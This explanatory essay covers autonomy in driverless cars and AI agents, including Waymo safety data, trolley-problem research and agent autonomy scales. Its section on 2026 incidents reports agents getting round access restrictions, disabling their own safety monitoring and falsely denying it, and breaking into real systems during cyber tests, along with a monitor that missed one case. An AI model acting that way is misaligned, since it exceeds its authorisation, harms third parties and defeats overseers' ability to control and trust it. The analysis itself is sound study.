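The passenger picks the destination, and the software decides the rest. Suppose a level 4 car is doing 40 km/h on a two-way street and catches up with a cyclist. Parked cars line the kerb, and another car is approaching.

The software first has to identify what is around the car. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) lists the usual equipment as cameras, radar, laser sensors and short-range ultrasonic sensors, and notes that several neural networks may process their data in real time. The output is something like a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a probable type.

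The software then predicts what other road users will do. The cyclist will probably keep straight on, but she might swing out if somebody opens a car door. The approaching car will probably stay in its lane. The software estimates how likely each outcome is and has to allow for the unlikely ones too.

A planner then generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and scores them. In a typical design, a path scores worse if it makes a collision more likely or more serious, breaks a traffic rule, requires hard braking or loses time. The car follows the path with the best total score. Some newer systems train one network to do most of this, so the trade-offs are learned during training and engineers can't read them off a list.

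The car follows only the first fraction of a second of its chosen path before it repeats the cycle with fresh data. If the cyclist wobbles, the car accounts for it in the next cycle. If a sensor fails, or no path looks acceptable, the car slows down, pulls over or stops where it is.

An early mistake by the software can ruin its later decisions. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to LaCroix, the software kept changing its classification of her and made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so it never made a usable prediction of where she was going. The car's safety driver was not watching the road.

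### What remote staff can and cannot do

Driverless taxi companies employ people who can see through a car's cameras from an office. At Waymo, they answer questions from the car, such as whether a lane is closed, and can propose a path in a difficult spot. The car still does the driving and may reject the proposal. Staff can also talk to passengers or send a colleague to move a stranded car.

Remote staff can help a car that has stopped or slowed down, but they cannot respond fast enough when a child runs out in front of a moving one. If the picture takes a quarter of a second to arrive and the reply takes another quarter, a car doing 50 km/h travels 7 m before the reply reaches it, and that leaves out the time a person needs to think.

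Martins Martinho Bessa (2022) compared industry reports with the academic literature in *Empirical Essays in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* and found that companies disagree about how much authority to give them. California's updated rules set new standards for remote staff, according to Sierra Daily News.

### Miles and crashes

Waymo runs in 15 American cities, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, cites figures from November 2026 of more than half a million trips and about 6 million driverless miles a week. By the end of June, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in the five areas that it includes in its safety comparison. It reports these rates per million miles:

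| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The top row represents about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. The advantage varies a lot by crash type. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

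Waymo takes data on its own crashes from federally required reports, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records in the same counties. It adjusts the human benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most. Since people fail to report many crashes, it also assumes that police records miss 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. Without that assumption, the injury benchmark would fall to about 2.6 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

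A company's study of its own product needs an outside check. The best one is *Rise of the machines* (2026), by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of IIHS, although Waymo lists the institute among its research partners. They read the reports of 736 crashes on public roads between 2021 and 2024 with the automation switched on, and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes that met this standard than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

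The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable. That is plausible, but the good figures depend on the same judgments, so they should be treated with some caution too.

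The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people aboard to be hurt. This surely makes the overall injury rate lower than the driving alone would, but it can't explain why crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93% and those that injured cyclists by 86%, since those people were outside the car.

Streetsblog also complains that human drivers are far too low a standard, and the benchmark does include drunk and exhausted drivers. Waymo agrees that a comparison with sober drivers would be valuable, but says nobody has good local figures for how many miles sober people drive. A comparison with professional taxi drivers would be fairer still, because those are the drivers a robotaxi replaces, but there are no public data for that either.

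Adjusting the data cannot fill some gaps in the comparison. The cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The benchmark excludes freeways, and the comparison includes no city with much snow. It also provides little evidence about deaths. American drivers kill a little over one person per 100 million miles, so only about three deaths would be expected over 271 million miles. These findings apply only to Waymo. Other companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

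On this evidence, Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the city streets where they operate. The exact percentage reduction is uncertain, but the objections are too small to reverse the result.

### Three failures in California

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 m. She survived with serious injuries. Engineers hired by Cruise to investigate found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and that it was programmed to move the car out of traffic after that kind of impact.

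People had written the rule to pull over after a minor collision because doing so is usually courteous. The Cruise car decided only what kind of collision had happened, and it decided wrongly. Almost any human driver would have known that a person had just gone under the car and would have stayed put. A train that stops after an alarm waits for someone to find out what happened, but the Cruise car was allowed to move again based on its own classification.

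The opposite weakness appeared on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put traffic lights out across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars were programmed to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind, and cars blocked intersections while they waited.

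These cars were at step 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, waiting for a person's approval. Waymo had added the check as a precaution when its fleet was small. The check made sense when a single car needed help, but in a city-wide power cut all of them need it at once. A fallback that relies on people needs enough staff for peak demand, because a car stopped in an intersection can delay a fire engine.

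The third failure concerns rules that change at short notice. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a stretch of Route 101 that was closed for construction, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). On another freeway, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt and no car hit anything at the construction site, but the DMV still found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company, which had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, then suspended it everywhere else.

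Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars for two faults, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall over cars that drove past ramp-closure signs. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the federal road safety agency is also asking whether a 2025 software fix stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said the fix was fully in place.

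Little of this appears in the injury figures. A car with an excellent crash record can still drive past a stopped school bus, and parents are right to object. A row of cones or a raised hand is an instruction from someone with authority, and the software has to recognise it from images. California now avoids this problem in emergencies by letting officials send companies an electronic order that closes an area to driverless cars. Any car already inside must leave. Railways similarly close track through the signalling, instead of relying on someone on the train to see a flag.

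### The Moral Machine

In all three failures, the software misread a situation or had no good rule for it, and none required a choice between victims. Yet Martins Martinho Bessa found that the trolley problem dominates the academic literature on the ethics of driverless cars. The industry's reports do not discuss such dilemmas and only allude to unavoidable crashes.

A car could face a real dilemma, since it can steer. LaCroix accepts that this is possible, if perhaps exceedingly rare. The car would have to be unable to stop but still able to steer accurately, and it would have to determine correctly that somebody would die on either path. These conditions rarely occur together, because cars can stop quickly. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h stops in about 12 m, while a train braking at 1 m/s² from the same speed needs nearly 100 m. Braking also makes a collision less severe whichever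 way the car is pointing, and hard steering uses up grip that the tyres need for braking. So the best response to a person in the road is nearly always to brake, which doesn't require the car to identify the person.

In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues used an online game to study the rare case in which a driverless car is about to crash. Players chose between two outcomes, such as staying on course and killing three elderly pedestrians or swerving into a barrier and killing the car's passengers. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. Each session had 13 scenarios, and the game collected nearly 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories.

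Players strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. The players were volunteers with internet access, so even 40 million choices don't fairly represent the world's opinion.

Awad described the aim as finding out what people prefer. But he and two of his co-authors also helped to propose a voting system that would use the data to automate such decisions. The bioethicist John Harris attacked that step in *The Immoral Machine* (2020). In his reconstruction of the reasoning, researchers find out what the public would prefer, present this as public acceptance, and treat the acceptance as moral permission to program cars to spare some people and condemn others. Harris denies that a preference can give this permission. If most players would run over a homeless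 man to save an executive, their preference would not give a carmaker the right to kill the homeless man.

LaCroix argues that testing a car's software against the survey measures only how often it agrees with the majority, so calling 95% agreement an ethics score is a category mistake. He adds that philosophers invented these cases to find out why people's intuitions differ from one case to the next, and that a dilemma has no right answer by design.

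The last claim goes too far. Foot, for one, thought her driver's case had a plain answer. But the objection doesn't depend on that claim, because a vote is a poor way to find the right answer even if every trolley case has one. LaCroix considers the reply that there are no moral facts, in which case public opinion may be the closest thing to a standard. He grants that the survey would then be the right tool, but says researchers should state that they are measuring opinion.

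The experiment can still help regulators learn, before a crash happens, which policies would cause an outcry. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government ruled out choosing between victims by age or other personal features. Awad and colleagues' results suggest that many people would find this rule hard to accept when children are involved.

### How much room to give a cyclist

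Awad and colleagues asked how people expect cars to divide the risk of harm between road users. A car constantly divides this risk through its speed past a school, its distance from the car in front and the gap it leaves when it overtakes, but hardly ever by choosing who dies.

The cyclist from earlier will do as an example, and every number in it is invented. Suppose that hitting her counts as 50 units of harm, hitting the oncoming car as 30, and being hit gently from behind as 2. The expected harm of an option is the sum, over everything that might go wrong, of its probability times its harm:

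E = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃

For a million repetitions of the same situation, the options might look like this:

| Option | Hits cyclist | Hits oncoming car | Hit from behind | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass her with a 1 m gap | 20 | 1 | 0 | 1,030 |
| Pass her with a 2 m gap | 4 | 6 | 0 | 380 |
| Wait behind her | 1 | 0 | 5 | 60 |

Waiting is the safest option, but a million waits of 20 seconds each add up to about 5,600 hours of delay. Someone has to decide how many hours of delay count as much as one unit of harm, because no sensor can measure that. If the answer is 10 hours, the delay adds 556 units of harm to waiting, and the car should pass with a 2 m gap. If it is 100 hours, the delay adds only 56 units, and waiting is the best choice.

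Adding up the harm also leaves out who bears it. Suppose that the oncoming traffic is heavier, so that the wide pass leads to 30 collisions with oncoming cars instead of 6, and nothing else changes. Its expected harm rises to 1,100, slightly more than the 1,030 for the close pass. If the designers have given delay enough weight to rule out waiting, the car will now choose the close pass. Of the 1,030 units of harm, 1,000 then fall on the cyclist, who has no car body to protect her and endangers others least. A designer who finds this unfair could limit the risk that the car may impose on any one person, even if that raises the total.

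Jean-François Bonnefon, who co-wrote "The Moral Machine experiment", has called this kind of trade-off a statistical trolley problem. The name fits because, over enough miles, somebody will be hurt who would have been safe under a different setting. Unlike in the usual trolley problem, nobody has to pick the victim, and there is time to argue about the setting, test it and change it. A setting in Waymo's software governs thousands of cars, so one that lets them pass too close to cyclists could endanger far more people than a single driver who does the same. California law requires drivers to leave at least three feet when they overtake a bicycle, so the 1 m pass would be just within the law, and whoever sets the weights decides whether to leave more room.

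## What AI agents decide when they act through software

An AI agent often has to work out what its user means, because people give it tasks in ordinary language and leave it to decide what would count as finishing them. A driverless taxi doesn't have to do this when a passenger gives it an address.

### A language model in a loop

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. By itself, it can only produce text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that treats some of that text as commands to, for example, open a file, search the web or send an email. Each of these abilities is called a tool.

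Suppose that a company asks an agent to sort out its unpaid invoices. The software passes the model this request, some standing instructions and a list of tools. Then the loop begins:

1. The model writes a plan, perhaps to list the overdue invoices, compare them with the bank records and remind the customers who still owe money.
2. It writes a command that calls a tool, such as a search of the accounts for invoices more than 30 days old.
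3. The software runs the command and adds the result to the text.
4. The model reads the longer text, checks whether the result is what it needed, and changes the plan if necessary.
5. The loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished, asks the user a question, or reaches a limit on time or cost.

A driverless car runs a similar cycle many times a second, but it can only steer, brake and accelerate. An agent can do anything its tools allow, and if it can run code, it can write new tools for itself.

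Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, complain that the word "agent" has no standard definition and that even the leading AI companies stress different things. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic reserves the word for systems in which the language model directs its own process and its use of tools. A program that always calls the same three tools in the same order might be an agent under OpenAI's definition but would not be one under Anthropic's.

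*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents work on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messages, files and a scheduler. Text files hold the agent's personality, instructions and memories, and the software shows them to the model at every turn. Every 30 minutes, the software prompts the model to check whether anything needs attention, so the agent can act even when nobody has written to it. The agent can edit all these files, including its own instructions, whereas a train's protection system works only if the train cannot change it.

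### Limits in ordinary language

A driverless train has a set distance it may travel, and it brakes if it would go further. An instruction to an AI agent such as "Sort out the unpaid invoices" has no such exact limit. It surely covers sending a polite reminder, and it may cover offering a customer more time. It probably doesn't cover threatening a customer's widow with court, but the wording doesn't rule that out. A human bookkeeper would know how the firm likes to treat people, and would ask if she wasn't sure. The agent has to work out what the instruction allows from its training and whatever text it has been able to read.

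Access to software doesn't establish what an agent is allowed to do with it. An agent with the password to a company's email account can send any message to anyone, although the person who shared the password probably only meant for it to send reminders. Unless designers write separate rules about what the agent may do, it has to infer its permissions.

The agent also works in an open environment, where it reads web pages and messages that its owner did not write. These reach the model as text, just as the owner's instructions do. If a debtor writes "please mark this invoice as paid", the agent has to recognise that the debtor has no authority over the accounts. An agent can get into trouble by obeying people it should ignore, as well as by failing to obey people with authority, as Waymo's cars did with police officers.

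Shapira and colleagues had twenty AI researchers spend two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. The agents resisted some of the tricks, but they obeyed people who were not their owners and gave away sensitive information. One agent that was trying to keep a secret had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program and did not properly check that the secret was gone.

### Five roles for the user

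*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by what the user does while the agent works. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Their example is an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. The user asks it to help them understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model, the tools and the request stay the same at every level.

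At level 1, the user is an operator, who plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report on request, and offers to complete lines of code when the user starts plotting data.

At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it, leaving the reading to the agent but keeping the work on hypotheses and data analysis. They work at the same time and share their findings in one document. The user can take over any of the agent's work if the agent starts repeating steps without making progress or inventing references.

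At level 3, the user is a consultant and the agent takes the lead. It asks which areas to explore and whether its references look reliable. If the user tells it to leave out the data analysis until the research questions are ready, it rewrites the plan. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but can't take over or freely edit its output.

At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent shows its plan without asking for comments and picks its own datasets. It contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs approval for an action. Before writing the report, it proposes a bullet-point format, which the user accepts or rejects.

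At level 5 the user is an observer who submits the request and gets a finished report. The user can read a log of what the agent is doing and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

The levels differ most clearly when an article is behind a login screen. At level 2, the agent tells the user, who decides whether to get access or skip the article. At level 4, the agent asks for a password and skips the article if it doesn't get one. At level 5, it has nobody to ask, so it keeps trying solutions or finds a way around the login screen.

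Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple program that does sums in the background all day has a lot. Developers can therefore use a more capable model without giving it more autonomy.

An agent's autonomy can be separated from its capability when the surrounding software enforces the limits. If the software refuses to run any command until the user clicks "approve", the limit holds however good or bad the model is. The two are harder to separate at level 4, because an agent can ask before every consequential action only if it is capable of telling which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem, and they also worry that users who have lost interest will approve requests without reading them. Either problem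 can leave a developer who designed a level 4 agent with something close to level 5.

### A scale borrowed from cars

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts carmakers' levels of driving automation. The scale runs from 0, where the system can act only as its user dictates, to 5, where it performs every task without oversight. At level 3 it does most tasks by itself but relies on the user for critical decisions. At level 4 it does every task by itself in certain circumstances, and people oversee it otherwise.

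They add three more scales. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity concerns how far the system can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality concerns how many kinds of task it can do. They score four systems, each out of 5:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
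| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude get the same autonomy score, although AlphaGo can only place stones on a board and Claude can operate a computer. This supports the complaint that a single level leaves out too much. The self-driving car scores higher on autonomy than Claude because it does a whole job by itself within its operating domain, but it can't do any other job.

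The efficacy scale suits software agents less well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, where the system affects the world only through people. An agent that deletes a company's customer records fits none of these, since it does real and perhaps permanent damage without touching a physical object or going through a person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel partly allow for this by noting that Claude can also act more directly through computer operations.

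Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale measures what a system can do by itself, so a better model may raise the score. The level on Feng and colleagues' scale changes only when the developer changes the user's role. Feng and colleagues' scale is more useful for deciding how much freedom to give an agent, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four-part profile is better for estimating the damage if that decision is wrong.

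### How much freedom people give their agents

The best data on agents in use come from Anthropic, which can study how customers use its own products. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, and measures how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Half of these stretches last less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, though this minimum then fell slightly.

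Claude Code asks for approval before each action unless the user changes the settings, so by default the user is an approver. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who have used it for 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking every action in advance.

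That is plausible, but interruptions show only that users were paying attention. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). The figures don't measure how many harmful actions users missed.

The agent also limits itself by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code does this more than twice as often on very complex tasks as on very simple ones, and on complex tasks it stops to ask more often than the user interrupts it. When it stopped itself, it offered the user a choice of approaches in 35% of cases and asked for approval or confirmation in 11%. Anthropic admits that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

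Anthropic looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved somehow. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Claude classified the actions and had no information about any checks that customers carried out elsewhere.

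Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made which types of decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as done, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. So most of these agents had constrained autonomy, with people choosing the goal and the agent choosing the steps. The study excludes agents that run without a user in the conversation, which Anthropic says account for a substantial share of activity. Those agents presumably have the most freedom.

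### Time horizons

Anthropic argues that agents could handle more autonomy than people give them. Its evidence includes the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time that people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR first times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, and then has the model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

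p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

A five-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent runs. The agent may finish in minutes, or fail, so the horizon doesn't mean that anyone could rely on it for a five-hour task. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would reach 80% reliability only on tasks that take a person less than about 7 hours, and 99% reliability only on tasks that take less than about 16 minutes.

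In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR (2026) estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They also found that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

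The trend in time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62.

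Ordinary work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's figures with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Judgment seems to be part of the difficulty. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful.

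For delegation, whether an agent's tasks can be checked matters more than the exact length of its time horizon. A company can test whether a program runs, but not whether a letter to a widow was a good idea. A long time horizon on checkable tasks is weak evidence that an agent can be left alone with decisions that can't be tested this way.

### The incidents of 2026

In several incidents in 2026, agents bypassed restrictions that kept them from finishing a task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the mildest cases, in which Claude got around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact. Claude treated the restrictions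 much as Feng and colleagues' level 5 agent treats a login screen, although nobody had decided to give Claude that much freedom.

*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done it.

The most serious incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, where the agents' task was to break into something. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet. The models, which had been told they had no internet access, broke into real systems. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during another test. METR investigated and found that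 about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

One of Anthropic's models recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and that it was therefore allowed to attack, because the test network could reach the company and the company's name matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

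How often this happens depends on the setting. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records and found only four such incidents, but in most of those records its models had no comparable opportunity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests by the British government's AI Security Institute with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, a Claude model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Both companies' cybersecurity tests are a poor guide to ordinary office work, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it builds into its public models.

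### Knowing when to hand over

A careful employee in any of these situations would have stopped and asked. Shapira and colleagues rated their agents on a scale by the computer scientist Reuth Mirsky, a co-author of the study. On this scale, a level 2 agent carries out well-defined parts of a task by itself, while a level 3 agent also notices when a situation is beyond its competence and hands control to a person. They placed their agents at level 2 because the agents sent emails, ran commands and managed files, but did not reliably recognise when a situation was beyond their competence or when they should defer to their owner.

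The same agents often asked for help they didn't need, and tended to request detailed instructions even when told to act autonomously. Bugs in the scheduling software may explain some of this, but the pattern continued after an update. Making agents more cautious in general would therefore not solve the problem, because they would ask even more unnecessary questions and might still fail to ask when it mattered. The study can't show how often agents fail in this way, since its participants were looking for failures.

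### Over-persistence or something worse

The incidents may have happened because agents keep pursuing an assigned task past the point where they should stop. They may also have a worse cause, such as an agent having an aim of its own. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases in which a model acts on its own motivation against the user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or trying to influence an evaluation.

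OpenAI told ABC News that the weakening of its monitoring could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that account in September, after finding that making it more obvious to one model, Claude Mythos 5, that it was on the real internet hardly changed what the model did, and that only unambiguous evidence made it stop. Anthropic now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

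Over-persistence fits most of this evidence. Anthropic's models kept working on the exercise they had been given, and some tried to abandon it. But Anthropic was assessing its own products, and it published before METR's independent investigation of those incidents. METR's findings about OpenAI's agents are harder to classify. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored, which is related to the task but which nobody had asked them to do.

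The false denial at OpenAI is the most worrying detail, because lying about a finished action doesn't obviously help complete a task. It may have been a mistake, since Shapira and colleagues' agents also reported finishing jobs they had not finished. When questioned afterwards, Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answer. Neither case proves that an agent had a hidden aim, but both are reasons not to rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

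Calling over-persistence "benign" also understates its danger. Anthropic tested whether new monitoring software, which checks a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have caught the incidents. It would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the software to treat the incident as a simulation.

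## How constrained autonomy differs from moral decision-making

The AI agents in the incidents of 2026 chose their own steps, and some got around restrictions. People would say that an employee who did the same had made a bad moral decision. It is less clear that the agents made a moral decision at all, because moral decision-making involves several abilities, and a machine can have some without the others.

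### Four abilities

Deployed machines are best at choosing how to achieve goals that people have set. For instance, a train coasts to save electricity, a car plans a path around a parked van, and an agent searches the accounts before it writes to anyone. Constrained autonomy consists mostly of this ability, which can serve good or bad goals. A navigation system, for example, can find the quickest route to a bank for either a customer or a robber.

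Choosing goals is a different ability from choosing how to pursue them. A lawyer who retrains as a nurse changes what she is trying to achieve as well as how she works. The ability to choose goals isn't moral in itself either, because burglars have it too.

People can also judge that a rule does not fit a particular case. Suppose a park bans vehicles to keep visitors safe, and somebody collapses by the pond. The ambulance driver goes in anyway, because obeying the ban now would defeat its purpose. An agent that bypasses a login screen to reach an article has not necessarily made this kind of judgment, because it may have treated the screen as an inconvenience and may not have considered what it is for.

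Finally, people can act for moral reasons. Kant described a shopkeeper who gives a child the right change because cheating would be bad for business. A better shopkeeper would give the same change because it is wrong to cheat a child, and a bystander could not tell the two apart. *Engineering Moral Machines*, by Fisher, List and colleagues, reports on a seminar that discussed whether machines need to get only the "how" of moral action right, or the "why" as well. The "why" seems to matter when circumstances change. A shopkeeper who cares only about his business may well cheat a tourist he will never see again, and a machine that behaves well for the wrong reason may misbehave in situations that nobody tested.

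How much autonomy an agent has doesn't determine whether it acts for moral reasons. A clever burglar can choose his goals and methods, and recognize when a rule no longer serves its purpose, without ever acting for a moral reason. A private soldier with almost no say over his goals may still share his water with a prisoner because the man is thirsty.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The best-known classification of ethical machines comes from the philosopher James Moor's *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006). He restated it with examples in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*.

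An ethical-impact agent is one whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. The robot jockeys that ride racing camels in Qatar also qualify, because they reduce the exploitation of children as riders.

An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design. For example, a cash machine must pay out the right amount, and it checks the customer's balance and often limits daily withdrawals. Moor calls this a kind of built-in virtue. Machines can also have built-in vices, as when a virus sets up a computer to send spam.

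An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. Moor says it acts from ethics, not merely according to ethics, which is the difference between the two shopkeepers.

A full ethical agent makes ethical judgments and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something). Normal adult humans are the standard example.

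Moor wanted engineers to aim for explicit agents, since full agents might never exist and implicit ones were too modest a goal. He thought an explicit agent needs consciousness no more than a chess player does, though many philosophers disagree. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the weaker kinds are not agents at all. That seems right about the watch, but it is mainly an objection to the word "agent". A machine with safety built in would still differ from one that reasons about safety, whatever we call them.

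### Wallach and Allen's two dimensions

Wallach and Allen, in their book *Moral Machines* (2009), placed machines along two dimensions instead of in four boxes. Yale Scientific's *Machine Morality*, an article written with Wallach's help, explains them. Autonomy is what a technology has the power to do, and ethical sensitivity is what inputs it can use in making decisions. A hammer has neither. As both increase, a machine moves through three stages:

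- Operational morality: the moral significance of what the machine does lies entirely with the people who design and use it. They can anticipate the situations it will meet and program a response to each.
- Functional morality: the machine can make moral judgments in choosing a course of action, without direct instructions from people.
- Full moral agency: the machine is a moral agent in the way that a person is.

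The definition of sensitivity is too loose. Yale Scientific describes a thermostat as sensitive to temperature, but temperature is not a moral consideration. A thermostat would be sensitive in the relevant way if it turned up the heating because an old man was shivering, but not if it only responded to 17°C, even if he benefited equally. Sensitivity is a useful dimension only if it measures how well a machine detects things such as distress, consent or danger to a person.

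### Five machines on both scales

Moor classed cash machines and autopilots as implicit agents, and Wallach and Allen used the autopilot as an example of functional morality. The other classifications below follow from their definitions.

| Machine | Moor | Wallach and Allen |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Ethical-impact, or implicit if it has a safety cut-out | Operational at most |
| Cash machine | Implicit | Operational |
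| Autopilot | Implicit | Functional |
| Unattended train | Implicit | Operational or functional |
| AI agent | Implicit or explicit | Functional, but operational where other software enforces its limits |

Wallach and Allen rank the autopilot higher because they consider autonomy as well as sensitivity, and an autopilot has a lot of autonomy. But it makes no moral judgments, so it does not fit their description of functional morality. Yale Scientific later reported Wallach as saying that even the most advanced machines of the day had only operational morality, which would move the autopilot down to that level.

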